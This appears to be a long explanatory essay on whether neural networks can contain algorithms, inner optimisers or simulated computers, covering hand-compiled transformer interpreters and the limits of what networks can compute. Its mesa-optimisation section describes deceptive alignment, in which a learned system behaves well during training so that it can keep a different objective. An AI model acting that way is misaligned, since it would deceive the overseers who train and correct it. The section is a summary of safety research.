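# Whether a trained neural network can contain a computer: internal algorithms, inner optimisers and simulated machines

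## What it means to say that a network contains a computer

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the layout of the function and a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers until the outputs score well on examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", so researchers then have to find out what method the finished network uses to get its answers.

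Researchers who have looked inside trained neural networks often describe what they find in terms from computer science. They report that a network runs an algorithm, carries out a learning procedure of its own, simulates a game board, or works as a programmable machine. Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and it is easy to take evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one.

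### How a transformer computes

Most of the networks in question are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Speech and Language Processing* as the standard architecture for large language models. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

A network's weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay fixed when people use the network. Its activations are temporary numbers that it computes while processing one input. Very loosely, the weights are like an ordinary computer's wiring, and the activations are like its working memory. One run of an input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

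At the start of a forward pass, each token becomes a list of numbers, one list per position in the text. In every layer, attention first scores the earlier positions for relevance to each position and brings in a mixture of their information. A feed-forward layer then transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing list instead of overwriting it, so each layer works with the accumulated results of the layers before it. In a standard transformer, as *Sightline* (2026) points out, only attention moves information from one position to another. An inner algorithm that combines two numbers from opposite ends of a prompt must therefore use attention to move at least one of them. The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position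 into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by probability (*Failure by Interference* (2025) gives the steps in full).

To write more than one token, the software uses a generation loop, which adds each chosen token to the input and runs the network again. A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of successive steps, however hard the problem. The loop can continue for thousands of passes, with the text so far serving as a scratchpad. "The model ran the program" can therefore mean that the model wrote out each intermediate result and read it back, or that everything happened in the activations of a single pass, which would be far more surprising.

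Training sets a model's weights, while prompting changes only the context and the activations (Vassar College course material, 2025). A model may still get better at a task when the prompt includes a few examples, which researchers call in-context learning.

### Four claims

The weakest claim is that a network carries out an algorithm, as a pocket calculator does. To add 47 and 38, the calculator adds the units, keeps a carry, and uses the carry when it adds the tens (it works in binary, but the principle is the same). A printed table of sums would give the same answer without any carrying. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes one way of thinking about networks in these terms, in which training finds weights that implement an algorithm and different parts of the network learn different steps.

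Every network carries out at least one algorithm, its own forward pass. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a trace of that pass the "straightforward explanation" of an output, which is always available but usually neither concise nor illuminating. Saying that a network carries out an algorithm is therefore informative only when someone names a particular procedure, such as addition with carries, and shows that the network follows it.

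The second claim is that the algorithm is itself one of learning or optimisation. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by closing a switch when the room is cold. It compares no alternatives, so it is not an optimiser in this sense, even though from outside it can look as if it is pursuing a temperature. A traditional chess program does optimise, because it generates possible moves, works out the replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. Learning is a similar kind of search, for settings that fit some data. Some researchers have argued that transformers do a version of this learning within a forward pass, by steps resembling gradient descent, the usual method of training.

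A chess program also illustrates the third claim, that a system simulates the states of another system, because it keeps a board in memory and updates it after each move. This simulation is separate from the search for a move. A website that displays a game in progress also keeps a board, but it never chooses a move. The thermostat again doesn't qualify, because its sensor tracks the room's temperature but nothing in it computes how that temperature will change.

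The remaining case is the interpreter, a procedure that reads a program as data and carries it out. A programmable computer is the obvious example, since the same hardware does something else when a different program is loaded. A basic calculator accepts only numbers and a choice among a few built-in operations, and no sequence of key presses will make it play chess. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the same distinction in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012). He holds that a computer must be programmable rather than merely implement a single computation, though perhaps it need not be universal, meaning able to compute anything that any computer can.

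For a network, then, the program has to arrive in the input. If setting the weights through training also counted as programming, every trained network would be programmable, and the fourth claim would add nothing to the first. The fourth claim also doesn't follow from the second and third. An ordinary chess program searches and simulates very well, but it doesn't accept programs as input the way an interpreter does.

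### Learned optimisers

The second claim is known as mesa-optimisation, and its founding text is Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system represents explicitly. Gradient descent fits the definition because it searches through possible weights for ones that lower the training error, and the paper calls it the base optimiser. If the network it produces also runs a search when in use, the network is a mesa-optimiser.

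The prefix "mesa", which the paper gives as Greek for "below", is a play on "meta", Greek for "above". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger explained that a meta-optimiser sits one level above the training process and a mesa-optimiser one level below it. LessWrong, a discussion site, lists "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemon" as earlier names and traces a similar idea to a 2003 post by Wei Dai. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to drop "daemon" because of its human connotations. They also warn against picturing a mesa-optimiser as a small agent inside the network. The term refers to the whole network when the algorithm it implements is an optimisation algorithm.

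The paper's best-known example is a bottle cap. (The bibliography of its web edition, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, credits a 2018 post by Daniel Filan, "Bottle caps aren't optimisers".) A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. The optimiser is the person who looked through possible designs and chose this one. The paper's central point about definitions is therefore that whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it implements internally, not on its input-output behaviour. If behaviour were the test, everything would count as an optimiser, because one can always write down an objective that awards 1 if a bottle cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, and the cap maximises that objective perfectly.

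Why would training produce such a thing? For many tasks it probably has no reason to. A handful of rules plays perfect tic-tac-toe. Chess has too many positions for ready-made rules, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play it well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. They put the intuition into a toy model. Suppose a task has N different situations, each needing its own policy. The base optimiser has P bits of "optimisation power" to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It can buy a network that performs x bits of search for itself in every situation, at a price of f(x), and spread the rest over the N situations as hand-tuned responses. It will then choose

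x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ].

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. If f rises at an increasing rate, the best choice is the point where one more bit of internal search requires N more bits of training, because that bit is useful in all N situations. The paper says the model rests on questionable simplifications, and it lists pressures against internal search. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half a search algorithm may score no better than none, so training might never produce a complete one. A penalty on running time would also favour stored heuristics, which are partial rules that give right answers without a general procedure.

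They worried that a learned search might pursue a different objective from the one used in training. Programmers specify the base objective, which is the score that training uses, but not the mesa-objective, which is the criterion the learned search applies. Training checks the mesa-objective only through the outputs it leads to. For example, suppose a maze-running system earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same score throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the system may steer expertly to the furniture.

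A network with no search in it could fail in the same way, through a simple habit of turning towards red. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that a real optimiser would pursue its mistaken goal competently in situations where habits break down. The paper warns in particular of a system capable enough to behave well during training in order to keep its own objective, which it calls deceptive alignment. On AXRP, Hubinger said he defines optimisers by their internal workings partly because a network that searches and a network made of heuristics can behave identically on the training data and very differently afterwards.

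"Risks from Learned Optimization", a theoretical paper from 2019, said that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that the lack of a general and precise definition of "optimiser" would make it hard to tell whether a given model was one. A footnote also leaves open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing a goal coherently. Looking for a search procedure inside a network would therefore not be enough to show whether the network is dangerous.

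### Simulated storms and simulated computers

Simulating a computation also performs it. If a phone runs a program that goes through the steps a pocket calculator takes to add two numbers, the phone really does add them. Simulating a storm, by contrast, does not produce a storm, because a storm is wind and water and a weather model contains neither.

Chalmers explains the difference by asking which properties survive when we replace the parts of a system but keep the pattern of cause and effect among them. Flying, digesting and being a hurricane do not survive, but carrying out a computation does, because on this account a computation is a specification of such a pattern. Chalmers also argues that minds survive. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, disagrees and compares thought to the heat of a furnace, which a computer can simulate but not produce. Their disagreement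 about minds does not affect the case of arithmetic.

A simulation carries out a computation only if it goes through the steps. A list of a calculator's answers reproduces its outputs but not its computation. Chalmers defines what a system must do to implement a computation. In the simplest case, a computation is a set of rules, each stating that from internal state S with input I the system moves to state S′ and gives output O′. A physical system implements the computation if some mapping f takes physical states, inputs and outputs to formal ones such that, for every rule, being in a state s with f(s) = S and receiving an input i with f(i) = I reliably causes a new state that maps to S′ and an output that maps to O′. In 47 + 38, for example, the state "carry 1" with the digits 4 and 3 must lead to the output 8 and the state "carry 0". "Reliably" means that the rules must also hold in cases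 that did not occur, so if the carry had been 0, the output would have been 7.

Ordinary computers often simulate other computers in software. The simulated computer is called a virtual machine, or guest, and the computer running it is the host. In the 1960s, IBM's CP/CMS system gave each user what looked like a separate System/360 computer, although they all shared one. An emulator for an old games console is an example of the simplest kind. The host's memory holds the guest's memory, the contents of its registers (the small stores a processor works on) and the address of its next instruction. The emulator reads that instruction, makes the specified change to the stored state, updates the address and repeats. Faster systems let the host's processor execute most guest instructions directly. Either way, a spreadsheet running on the guest produces correct sums. The host can also pause the guest,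 save its entire state to a file and restart it later, because the designers kept that state separate from everything else.

For a neural network to contain a computer in this sense, some of its activations, or some stretch of the text it generates, would have to hold the simulated machine's registers and memory. The network's ordinary operation would have to update them by that machine's rules, and the program would have to come from the input.

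### Five questions

Researchers have no agreed standard for such claims. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, name the lack of a precise notion of a valid interpretation as one of the two main difficulties in mechanistic interpretability. Still, five questions separate most strong claims from weak ones.

1. Do internal states match the algorithm's states? Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a miniature case. A circuit checks whether its first two inputs are equal, whether its last two are equal, and whether those two results agree. In a small network that does the same job, one pair of activations takes equal values exactly when the first two inputs match. That pair stands for the circuit's first intermediate result.

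2. Do those states cause the next ones? A network may contain a record of the carry that nothing later uses. The direct check is to change the record, for instance by an interchange intervention, which copies in activations from a run on another input. If 47 + 38 now comes out as 75, the record was doing the work of a carry.

3. Does the match hold on new inputs? Heuristics can agree with an algorithm on every example in a test set and come apart from it on longer numbers or stranger mazes. How far the new inputs differ from the training data matters more than how many there are.

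4. Can part of the input serve as a program? This one bears only on the claim that a network is an interpreter. It takes more than a prompt that switches between skills the network already has, as the operation keys on a calculator do. New programs, in combinations absent from training, should produce the computations they specify.

5. Is the inner computation a separable part? A virtual machine is, which is why its owner can copy it to another host. The computation in a network may instead be spread over the same weights and activations that do everything else. That would count against the word "contains", but not against mesa-optimisation as Hubinger and colleagues define it, since they never required a separate part.

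## Computers built into networks by hand

A network's weights are numbers, so a person can work them out on paper, or write a compiler (a program that translates other programs) to produce them, instead of training the network. Most of the five questions are easy to answer for a network made this way, because the builder decided in advance which activations would represent what. Such networks show what computations weights can implement, but they aren't evidence of what training produces.

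### A memory lookup and a logic gate

Attention compares lists of numbers. Every position supplies a key and a value, and the position that is reading forms a query. Each position's score is the dot product of the query and that position's key, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the reading position receives a mixture of the values in those proportions. To read exactly one memory cell, a builder has to make that cell's score much higher than the rest.

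*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) writes each memory cell's address in binary, with −1 in place of 0, so that attention can select a cell by its address. With three-digit addresses, cell 5 (101) has the key (1, −1, 1) and cell 4 (100) has the key (1, −1, −1). A query for cell 5 scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 against cell 5 and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 against cell 4. Every wrong address differs in at least one digit, and each differing digit lowers the score by 2. If all scores are multiplied by 10 before the softmax, as in *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026), cell 5 gets e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as much weight as cell 4. A later layer can round away the remaining error.

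*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) uses keys of only two numbers. Cell j has the key (2j, −j²), and a request for cell i is the query (i, 1). The score is 2ij − j², which equals i² − (i − j)² and is highest when j = i. For a request for cell 3, cells 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. The post prints the key without its minus sign, which would make the highest address always score highest. If a program has written to cell 3 twice, the two entries tie, so the builder also needs something like a small bonus for later positions.

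The feed-forward layers supply the logic. They use a function called relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Take the expression

relu(z − t + 1) − relu(z − t).

If z and t are whole numbers, this is 1 when z is at least t and 0 otherwise. With t = 5, z = 7 gives 3 − 2 = 1, z = 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and z = 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0. But z = 4.5 gives 0.5, so builders have to keep their sums to whole numbers.

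This threshold gate is enough for arithmetic. To add one column of two binary numbers, let z be the number of 1s among the two digits and the incoming carry. The new carry is 1 if z ≥ 2. The digit to write down is [z ≥ 1] − [z ≥ 2] + [z ≥ 3], where each bracket is the output of one gate. For 1 + 1 with no incoming carry, z is 2, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. These gates can make any digital circuit. A collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *threshold computers*, has processors made of threshold neurons, including one that runs programs from a standard C compiler.

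### From a number to a one-instruction computer

The idea of a computer in a network is older than transformers. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1995) that a recurrent network, whose neurons feed their outputs back to each other at every step, can simulate any Turing machine. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Computer scientists use it to define what is computable.)

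A single neuron's activation can store a stack of binary digits. The activation is a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. A stack with 1 on top and 0 underneath becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To read the top digit, the network computes 4 × 0.8125 − 2 = 1.25 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, which gives 1. To remove that digit, it computes 4 × 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25, the code for a stack holding a single 0. Two such stacks can represent a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the reading head.

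Each stored digit needs two more bits of precision, and the proof assumes that precision is unlimited. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the activation could hold only about four digits.

Giannou and colleagues put the memory in the input instead. Their transformer takes a grid of numbers whose columns are divided into a scratchpad, memory and the program. They call it a looped transformer because the entire output grid of each pass becomes the input to the next. A language model generating text also runs in a loop, but each pass adds only one token to the input.

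The machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ A, B, C subtracts the number in cell A from the number in cell B, stores the result in cell B, and jumps to instruction C if the result is zero or less. This instruction is enough to write any program. To add 38 (in cell X) to 47 (in cell Y), a programmer uses a spare cell Z that holds 0. Subtracting X from Z leaves −38 in Z. Subtracting Z from Y leaves 85 in Y. Subtracting Z from itself resets it to 0.

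On each pass through the loop, the transformer looks up the instruction at the program counter (the stored address of the current instruction), looks up the two numbers, subtracts, writes the result back, and either adds 1 to the counter or replaces it with C. The weights are the same for every program, so the transformer is an interpreter. With a more flexible instruction that can also multiply matrices, Giannou and colleagues' design can run a calculator, a small linear algebra library and even backpropagation, the main calculation in neural network training, all with 13 layers or fewer.

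### Percepta's interpreter

In March 2026 the AI company Percepta moved the idea closer to an ordinary language model. Tzamos describes a transformer that writes one token at a time, as a chatbot does, but its tokens record the steps of an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that programmers can compile C into. To add 3 and 5, the program puts 3 on a stack, puts 5 on top, adds them and outputs the result. The transformer writes 03, then 05, then 08, each with a note of how the stack changed. It then outputs 08 and halts. No instruction takes more than five tokens.

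A generation loop can only add text, so this machine never overwrites a memory cell. It reads a cell's current value from the latest entry that wrote to that cell. It tracks the program counter and stack height by adding up every change so far.

The network is tiny, with seven layers, a list of 36 numbers at each position, and about 64,000 weights, not counting the vocabulary tables. Each of its attention keys has only two numbers, so every key is a point on a plane. The key that best matches a query lies on the outer edge of these points, so the software can find it without scoring every earlier token. Lookup time therefore grows with the logarithm of the trace's length rather than with the length itself. Tzamos reports that the network produces more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor and correctly solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

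Percepta almost certainly compiled these weights rather than training them. Tzamos's post is confusing on this point, because he writes in one sentence that the model "learns an interpreter" and in the next refers to "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". Percepta's GitHub page is clearer and describes the code as a way to "compile programs directly into transformer weights". A third-party copy of the project, *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, also lists "analytical weight construction" among the parts still to be copied. The Sudoku result is therefore evidence that the compiler works, but it has no bearing on whether a transformer could learn to do the same.

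### Loom

Turkcan returned to the looped grid and built Loom, a much more practical machine. Loom has 22 instructions instead of one, needs only eight layers, and executes one instruction per forward pass. It needs so few layers because it turns every instruction into a subtraction. To copy a number, Loom subtracts 0 from it, and to add 38 it subtracts −38. When a program adds 38 to 47, the layers divide the work as follows.

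| Layer | Job | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the instruction | Finds "add" and two addresses |
| 2 | Read the numbers and prepare them | Sets up 47 and −38 |
| 3 | Follow pointers, tidy the scratchpad | No pointer to follow |
| 4 | Subtract | 47 − (−38) = 85 |
| 5 | Write to memory | Puts 85 where 47 was |
| 6 | Test for a jump, add 1 to the program counter | No jump |
| 7 | Choose the next instruction | Takes the next in line |
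| 8 | Correct small errors | Rounds the stored digits |

Turkcan subtracts eight-bit numbers by working out all eight binary digits of the answer separately and at the same time. Passing borrows from column to column, as on paper, would seem to need a layer for each digit. For the digit worth P, D is the first number minus the second, keeping only that digit and the ones below it in each. The digit is 1 if D is at least P or between −P and −1, and otherwise it is 0. In 6 − 3, the digit worth 2 is 1 because D is 2 − 3 = −1, and the digit worth 4 is 0 because D is 6 − 3 = 3. Three threshold gates per digit determine which range D is in. Turkcan proved that the method works and also checked it on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers.

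The standard version of Loom has 4.7 million weights, of which 99.9% are zero. It has run a raycasting shooter and a playable game of Snake, both written in C. A Sudoku solver, also in C, ran on a smaller version that has fewer slots for instructions but more for data. Snake takes about 84 forward passes per move, at roughly 10 milliseconds a pass on a gaming graphics card. An ordinary program that executes the same instructions without the transformer gave the same results as Loom on all 111 tests.

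### A processor inside a language model

Unlike Percepta's interpreter and Loom, the model described in *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) can hold a conversation. In October 2026 the programmer Divyansh Agrawal compiled a processor into the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model from Alibaba. The processor uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, and occupies 11 extra layers in front of the original ones.

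Its memory depends on some of the layers in the Qwen3.5 models, called Gated DeltaNet layers. Each keeps a fixed-size table of numbers and updates it at every token. A trained model normally lets old entries fade and blends new ones in. But with the right weights, nothing fades and each write replaces exactly one row, so the table behaves like a computer's RAM.

OpenNET's *Qwenputer* (2026) reports that the processor passes the official RISC-V test suite and runs compiled C and MicroPython, a small version of Python. Tom's Hardware's *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights* reports that it also runs the game Doom. By 30 October, according to Willison's blog, Drew Breunig had put the processor of a Nintendo Entertainment System into the same Qwen model, mostly by asking Claude Opus 5.5 to build it. This version plays Super Mario Bros very slowly.

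When Qwen has a calculation to do, it writes a request in the format it learned for calling outside tools, and the processor layers write the reply. Agrawal stresses that there is no outside tool or runtime. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer* (2026), the model still needs a special driver program to load the processor's basic software into the table and to hide the processor's working from the Qwen layers. The arithmetic itself happens in the forward passes. On sets of 40 arithmetic questions, Qwenputer got between 97.5% and 100% right, about the same as plain Qwen with a Python tool (95% to 100%). A single wrong answer lowers the score by 2.5 points, and the error may well come from how Qwen posed the question rather than from the processor.

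Agrawal's next version, QwenPU, added a unit for working on many numbers at once and used the processor to run another language model, stories260K, which has 260,000 weights and writes children's stories. This model runs as a C program, one instruction after another, so Qwen processes about 53,000 tokens for every token of the story.

### A language model inside a language model

In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) trained a small story generator and compiled it directly, without a processor, into 40 layers placed in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each forward pass of the host model produces one character of the story.

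Exact arithmetic was the main obstacle. The bfloat16 format can represent every whole number up to 256 exactly, but not 257, and the sums inside a normal neural network would soon exceed 256. Chawla and Dhiman therefore trained the generator under restrictions. Its hidden neurons are all threshold gates that output 0 or 1. Most of its weights are −1, 0 or 1, and no neuron in the second or third hidden layer has more than 500 nonzero weights. The possible sums for any neuron then span at most 511, which is narrow enough for the gate, or its mirror image, to work without any number above 256. The generator takes as input the last 16 characters and eight tables that record which character followed a similar stretch of text earlier in the story.

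While a story is under way, the compiled layers set a "mute flag" that makes Qwen's own layers add nothing to the result. On ordinary text, the compiled layers output zero and Qwen behaves much as before. In a test of 16 prompts, the combined model continued 15 exactly as the original did. The separation between the two models is imperfect because Qwen's attention layers still store keys for the story's characters, but the software can skip Qwen's layers altogether during a story and produce the same characters. The inner computation is therefore a separable part, which was the criterion in the fifth question.

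The costs are considerable, as the figures from Chawla and Dhiman show.

| | QwenPU | LM², smaller host | LM², larger host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Host tokens per character | about 25,000 | 1 | 1 |
| File size | 26.7 GB | 18.1 GB | about 56 GB |
| Bits per character | 0.894 | 1.145 | 1.132 |

Bits per character measure how badly a model predicts unseen stories, so lower is better. A score of 0.894 means the model gives the correct next character a geometric average probability of about 54%, and 1.145 means about 45%. The figure for QwenPU comes from the original stories260K, but QwenPU runs a version with coarser weights, so the real gap may be smaller. Chawla and Dhiman's generator loses track of the characters in its stories within a few sentences. The 0.8B host would take up less than 2 GB on its own.

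By the definitions used so far, QwenPU contains a computer, because its processor can run any network that fits in its memory. LM² contains something closer to a pocket calculator, because its added layers can run only the network that Chawla and Dhiman compiled into them.

Abhishek Panigrahi and colleagues designed a more flexible system in *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (2023). Their outer transformer receives the weights of a smaller transformer as part of its input. In a single forward pass, it runs the smaller model on some text, computes approximately how to change the weights to predict that text better, updates them, and runs the improved model. An outer model with fewer than 2 billion weights can train an inner model with 125 million this way. One such update improved the inner model's results by 4 to 16 percentage points on average. This is an example of both the second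 and fourth claims, since the network carries out a learning procedure on a model it receives as data. Panigrahi and colleagues suggested that large trained models might be capable of similarly intricate subroutines, but they built their own outer model by hand.

### What a single pass cannot do

Every machine described so far that can run programs of arbitrary length does so by looping its network. Loom executes one instruction in eight layers, so an 80-layer version could execute about ten per pass, and a program of a thousand instructions would still need a loop.

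In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with the input's length. A circuit with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates can compute anything such a transformer can compute in one pass, and the circuit's width grows at most polynomially with the input. Complexity theorists call the class of problems these circuits can solve TC⁰. They expect many simple-looking tasks to fall outside it, such as keeping track of five cups through an arbitrarily long list of shuffles.

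The theorem concerns inputs that keep getting longer, so it doesn't rule out a big enough network that simply stores the answers for every list up to some length. A task that people do in many steps also doesn't necessarily need many layers. Loom's fourth layer, for example, handles all the borrows at once, even though carrying and borrowing look sequential. The cup problem is hard because, as far as anyone knows, it has no such shortcut.

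A loop removes the limit by letting each pass start from the results of the last one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that a transformer can solve the cup problem if the number of intermediate tokens it can write grows in proportion to the length of the input. If that number can grow polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Both results need slight changes to the standard transformer design. With no limit on the loop or the length of the text, transformers are as powerful as Turing machines. According to Turkcan's survey of this work, Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved this for transformers of constant size in 2025, and Hongjian Jiang and colleagues proved it in 2026 for softmax attention, the kind real models use.

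Universality theorems establish little about speed. A Turing machine must move along its tape one cell at a time to reach a distant symbol. The word-RAM is a theoretical machine closer to a real computer. It has numbered memory cells, each holding a number of limited size, and can read any cell in one step. Attention suits this design because a lookup takes the same number of layers however far back the cell is. For each instruction, Percepta's interpreter needs at most five tokens and Loom needs one pass, so both can run a word-RAM program almost step for step. Both have finite limits in practice, as a laptop does. The standard version of Loom has room for 928 instructions and 64 numbers.

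### Whether training would find such weights

These constructions show only that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent has to find them by starting from random weights and improving them in small steps, and threshold gates make that difficult. A gate's output changes only when z is between t − 1 and t. Elsewhere its slope is zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights. When they trained their story generator, Chawla and Dhiman had to work around this by treating each gate as if it had a nonzero slope.

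Compiled weights are also easy to damage. With t = 5 and z = 200, the gate computes 196 − 195 = 1. If further training made the first term just 1% too large, the answer would be 2.96, and every later gate that relied on it could go wrong. Putting an algorithm into a network before training therefore doesn't ensure that the algorithm will survive training. Qwenputer and LM² avoided this problem because their circuits were added to models that had already been trained.

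One theoretical reason for optimism is that training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and a small sum goes with a short program. Suppose the weights of a looped network contain an interpreter of fixed size and a program for it to run. Each extra bit of program adds only a little to the sum, so if a short program can produce some output, a network with a small sum can produce it too. Conversely, if every nonzero weight must have at least some fixed magnitude, a small sum allows only a few nonzero weights, so a short list can describe the whole network. Up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, the smallest possible sum then matches the Kolmogorov complexity of the output, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

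Weight decay thus pushes training towards compact algorithms and away from big tables of memorised answers. But no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so no training method can always find the smallest network. Gradient descent may stop at a table that fits the training data well enough.

Training can fail to find good weights even when they exist. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, describes an experiment by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues in which the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of small game-playing networks from scratch. Those networks beat others trained with a standard method for 100 million steps, though playing a simple game is much easier than interpreting programs.

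*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025), by Artur Back de Luca and colleagues, gives the most encouraging result for something nearer to a computer. It proves that gradient descent can teach two-layer networks to carry out a close relative of SUBLEQ without error, from surprisingly few examples. The proof applies to a large group of infinitely wide networks trained on examples that isolate the rule for each binary digit, whereas a language model learns from text that nobody arranged for that purpose.

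## Trained networks that run programs step by step

In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Jonas Degrave asked it to act as a Linux terminal and to reply to every command with only what the terminal would display. ChatGPT listed directories, stored text in a file and later showed the contents. It also gave the correct output for a program that prints the first ten prime numbers, and produced web pages although it had no internet connection. Degrave described this as a virtual machine inside ChatGPT.

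The prime-number program was very inefficient. It took 30 seconds on Degrave's laptop but only about 10 in ChatGPT, which is good evidence that ChatGPT never ran it. A short reply takes a few dozen forward passes, which allow perhaps a few thousand successive steps, while a laptop performs billions in 30 seconds. ChatGPT could also have recalled the first ten primes, since they are a very familiar list.

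Another user who repeated the experiment that week got mixed results. ChatGPT correctly worked out what a small C program would print after a command changed every "h" in the program's code to "g". But its calendar for 1926 was not quite right, and it failed on a short loop. The loop starts x at 6, lowers it by 1 each round until it reaches 2, and prints it in every round except the second. The correct output is 6, 4, 3, but ChatGPT printed 5, 4, 3, which looks like the output of an ordinary countdown loop.

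The loop is a good test because its result is hard to guess from its appearance. A more thorough tester would generate random programs with arbitrary names and numbers, compare the outputs with those of an ordinary computer, and check that changing a single instruction changes the output as it should. A system that only produces plausible terminal text will quickly fail these tests, even if its directory listings are convincing.

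### Video models of a computer screen

In *Neural Computers*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained video models to predict what appears on a computer's screen. They eventually aim to build a network that replaces the whole computer, with its activations serving as processor and memory. They trained the models only on recordings, without access to the internal state of the computers that produced them.

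One model of a computer terminal was trained on about 1,100 hours of public recordings, and another on roughly 128,000 scripted sessions. Given the first frame and a text description, each model generates the rest of a clip about five seconds long. On the scripted sessions, after 60,000 training steps, 54% of the characters and 31% of the lines in the generated clips matched the real recording.

The model did much worse at arithmetic, getting 4% of 100 problems typed into a terminal right. Google's Veo 3.1 got 2%. OpenAI's Sora 2 got 71%, possibly because a language model works out the answer before the video model draws it. Zhuge and colleagues raised their own model's score to 83% by rewriting the prompts. However, about half of the arithmetic captions used in training included the correct answer, and a rewritten prompt can supply it too. Zhuge and colleagues therefore treat the 83% as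 evidence that the model draws what the prompt describes, not that it can do arithmetic.

The desktop models trained on either about 1,400 hours of random mouse and keyboard activity or 110 hours of Claude carrying out tasks, and the smaller set produced better video. A model that received the cursor's coordinates drew the cursor in the right place only 8.7% of the time. Adding a picture of the cursor in its recorded position for every frame raised this to 98.7%, but made the task closer to copying the cursor than keeping track of it. All the tests replayed recorded actions, so nobody was using the models live. Windows and menus respond plausibly for a few seconds, which is at most weak support for the third claim, that a network simulates another system.

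### Prompting a universal machine

A language model can do better if each step is small and the prompt states the rules exactly. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used this approach in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* to make Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. They chose one of the smallest known, with 15 states and two tape symbols, and translated it into a Lag system, a model of computation from the 1960s.

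A Lag system keeps its memory as a queue of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the queue and deletes the first symbol. With the rule "AB gives A", ABC becomes BCA. A mark on one symbol shows where the Turing machine's head is, and the rules move the mark as the symbols cycle through the queue. The full system has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, all of which go into Gemini's prompt. Software outside the model supplies two symbols at a time and adds the model's reply to the end of the queue.

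Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini tested each of the 2,027 rules once, and Gemini applied them all correctly. They didn't need a long run, because every step of any run applies one of those rules and they had set the model to always give the same reply to the same prompt. A long run would also be very slow, since by their formula, moving the head one place to the right takes 840 calls to Gemini when the queue holds ten symbols.

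The result is limited evidence of Gemini's abilities, because the same paper proves that a 4-gram model, a table of which word follows each run of three words, can simulate any Turing machine in the same loop. Universality therefore requires only a reliable lookup table and a loop around it. Gemini did read its table from the prompt, which a 4-gram model cannot do, but the experiment used only one table. Schuurmans and colleagues also conjecture, without proof, that almost any language model with random weights is already a universal computer, and that training only makes its inputs and outputs understandable to people.

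### Models trained on running code

Another approach is to train a model on records of programs running. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) dates the first attempts to teach networks to execute code to 2014. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained transformers to predict the intermediate values in Python functions as well as their results.

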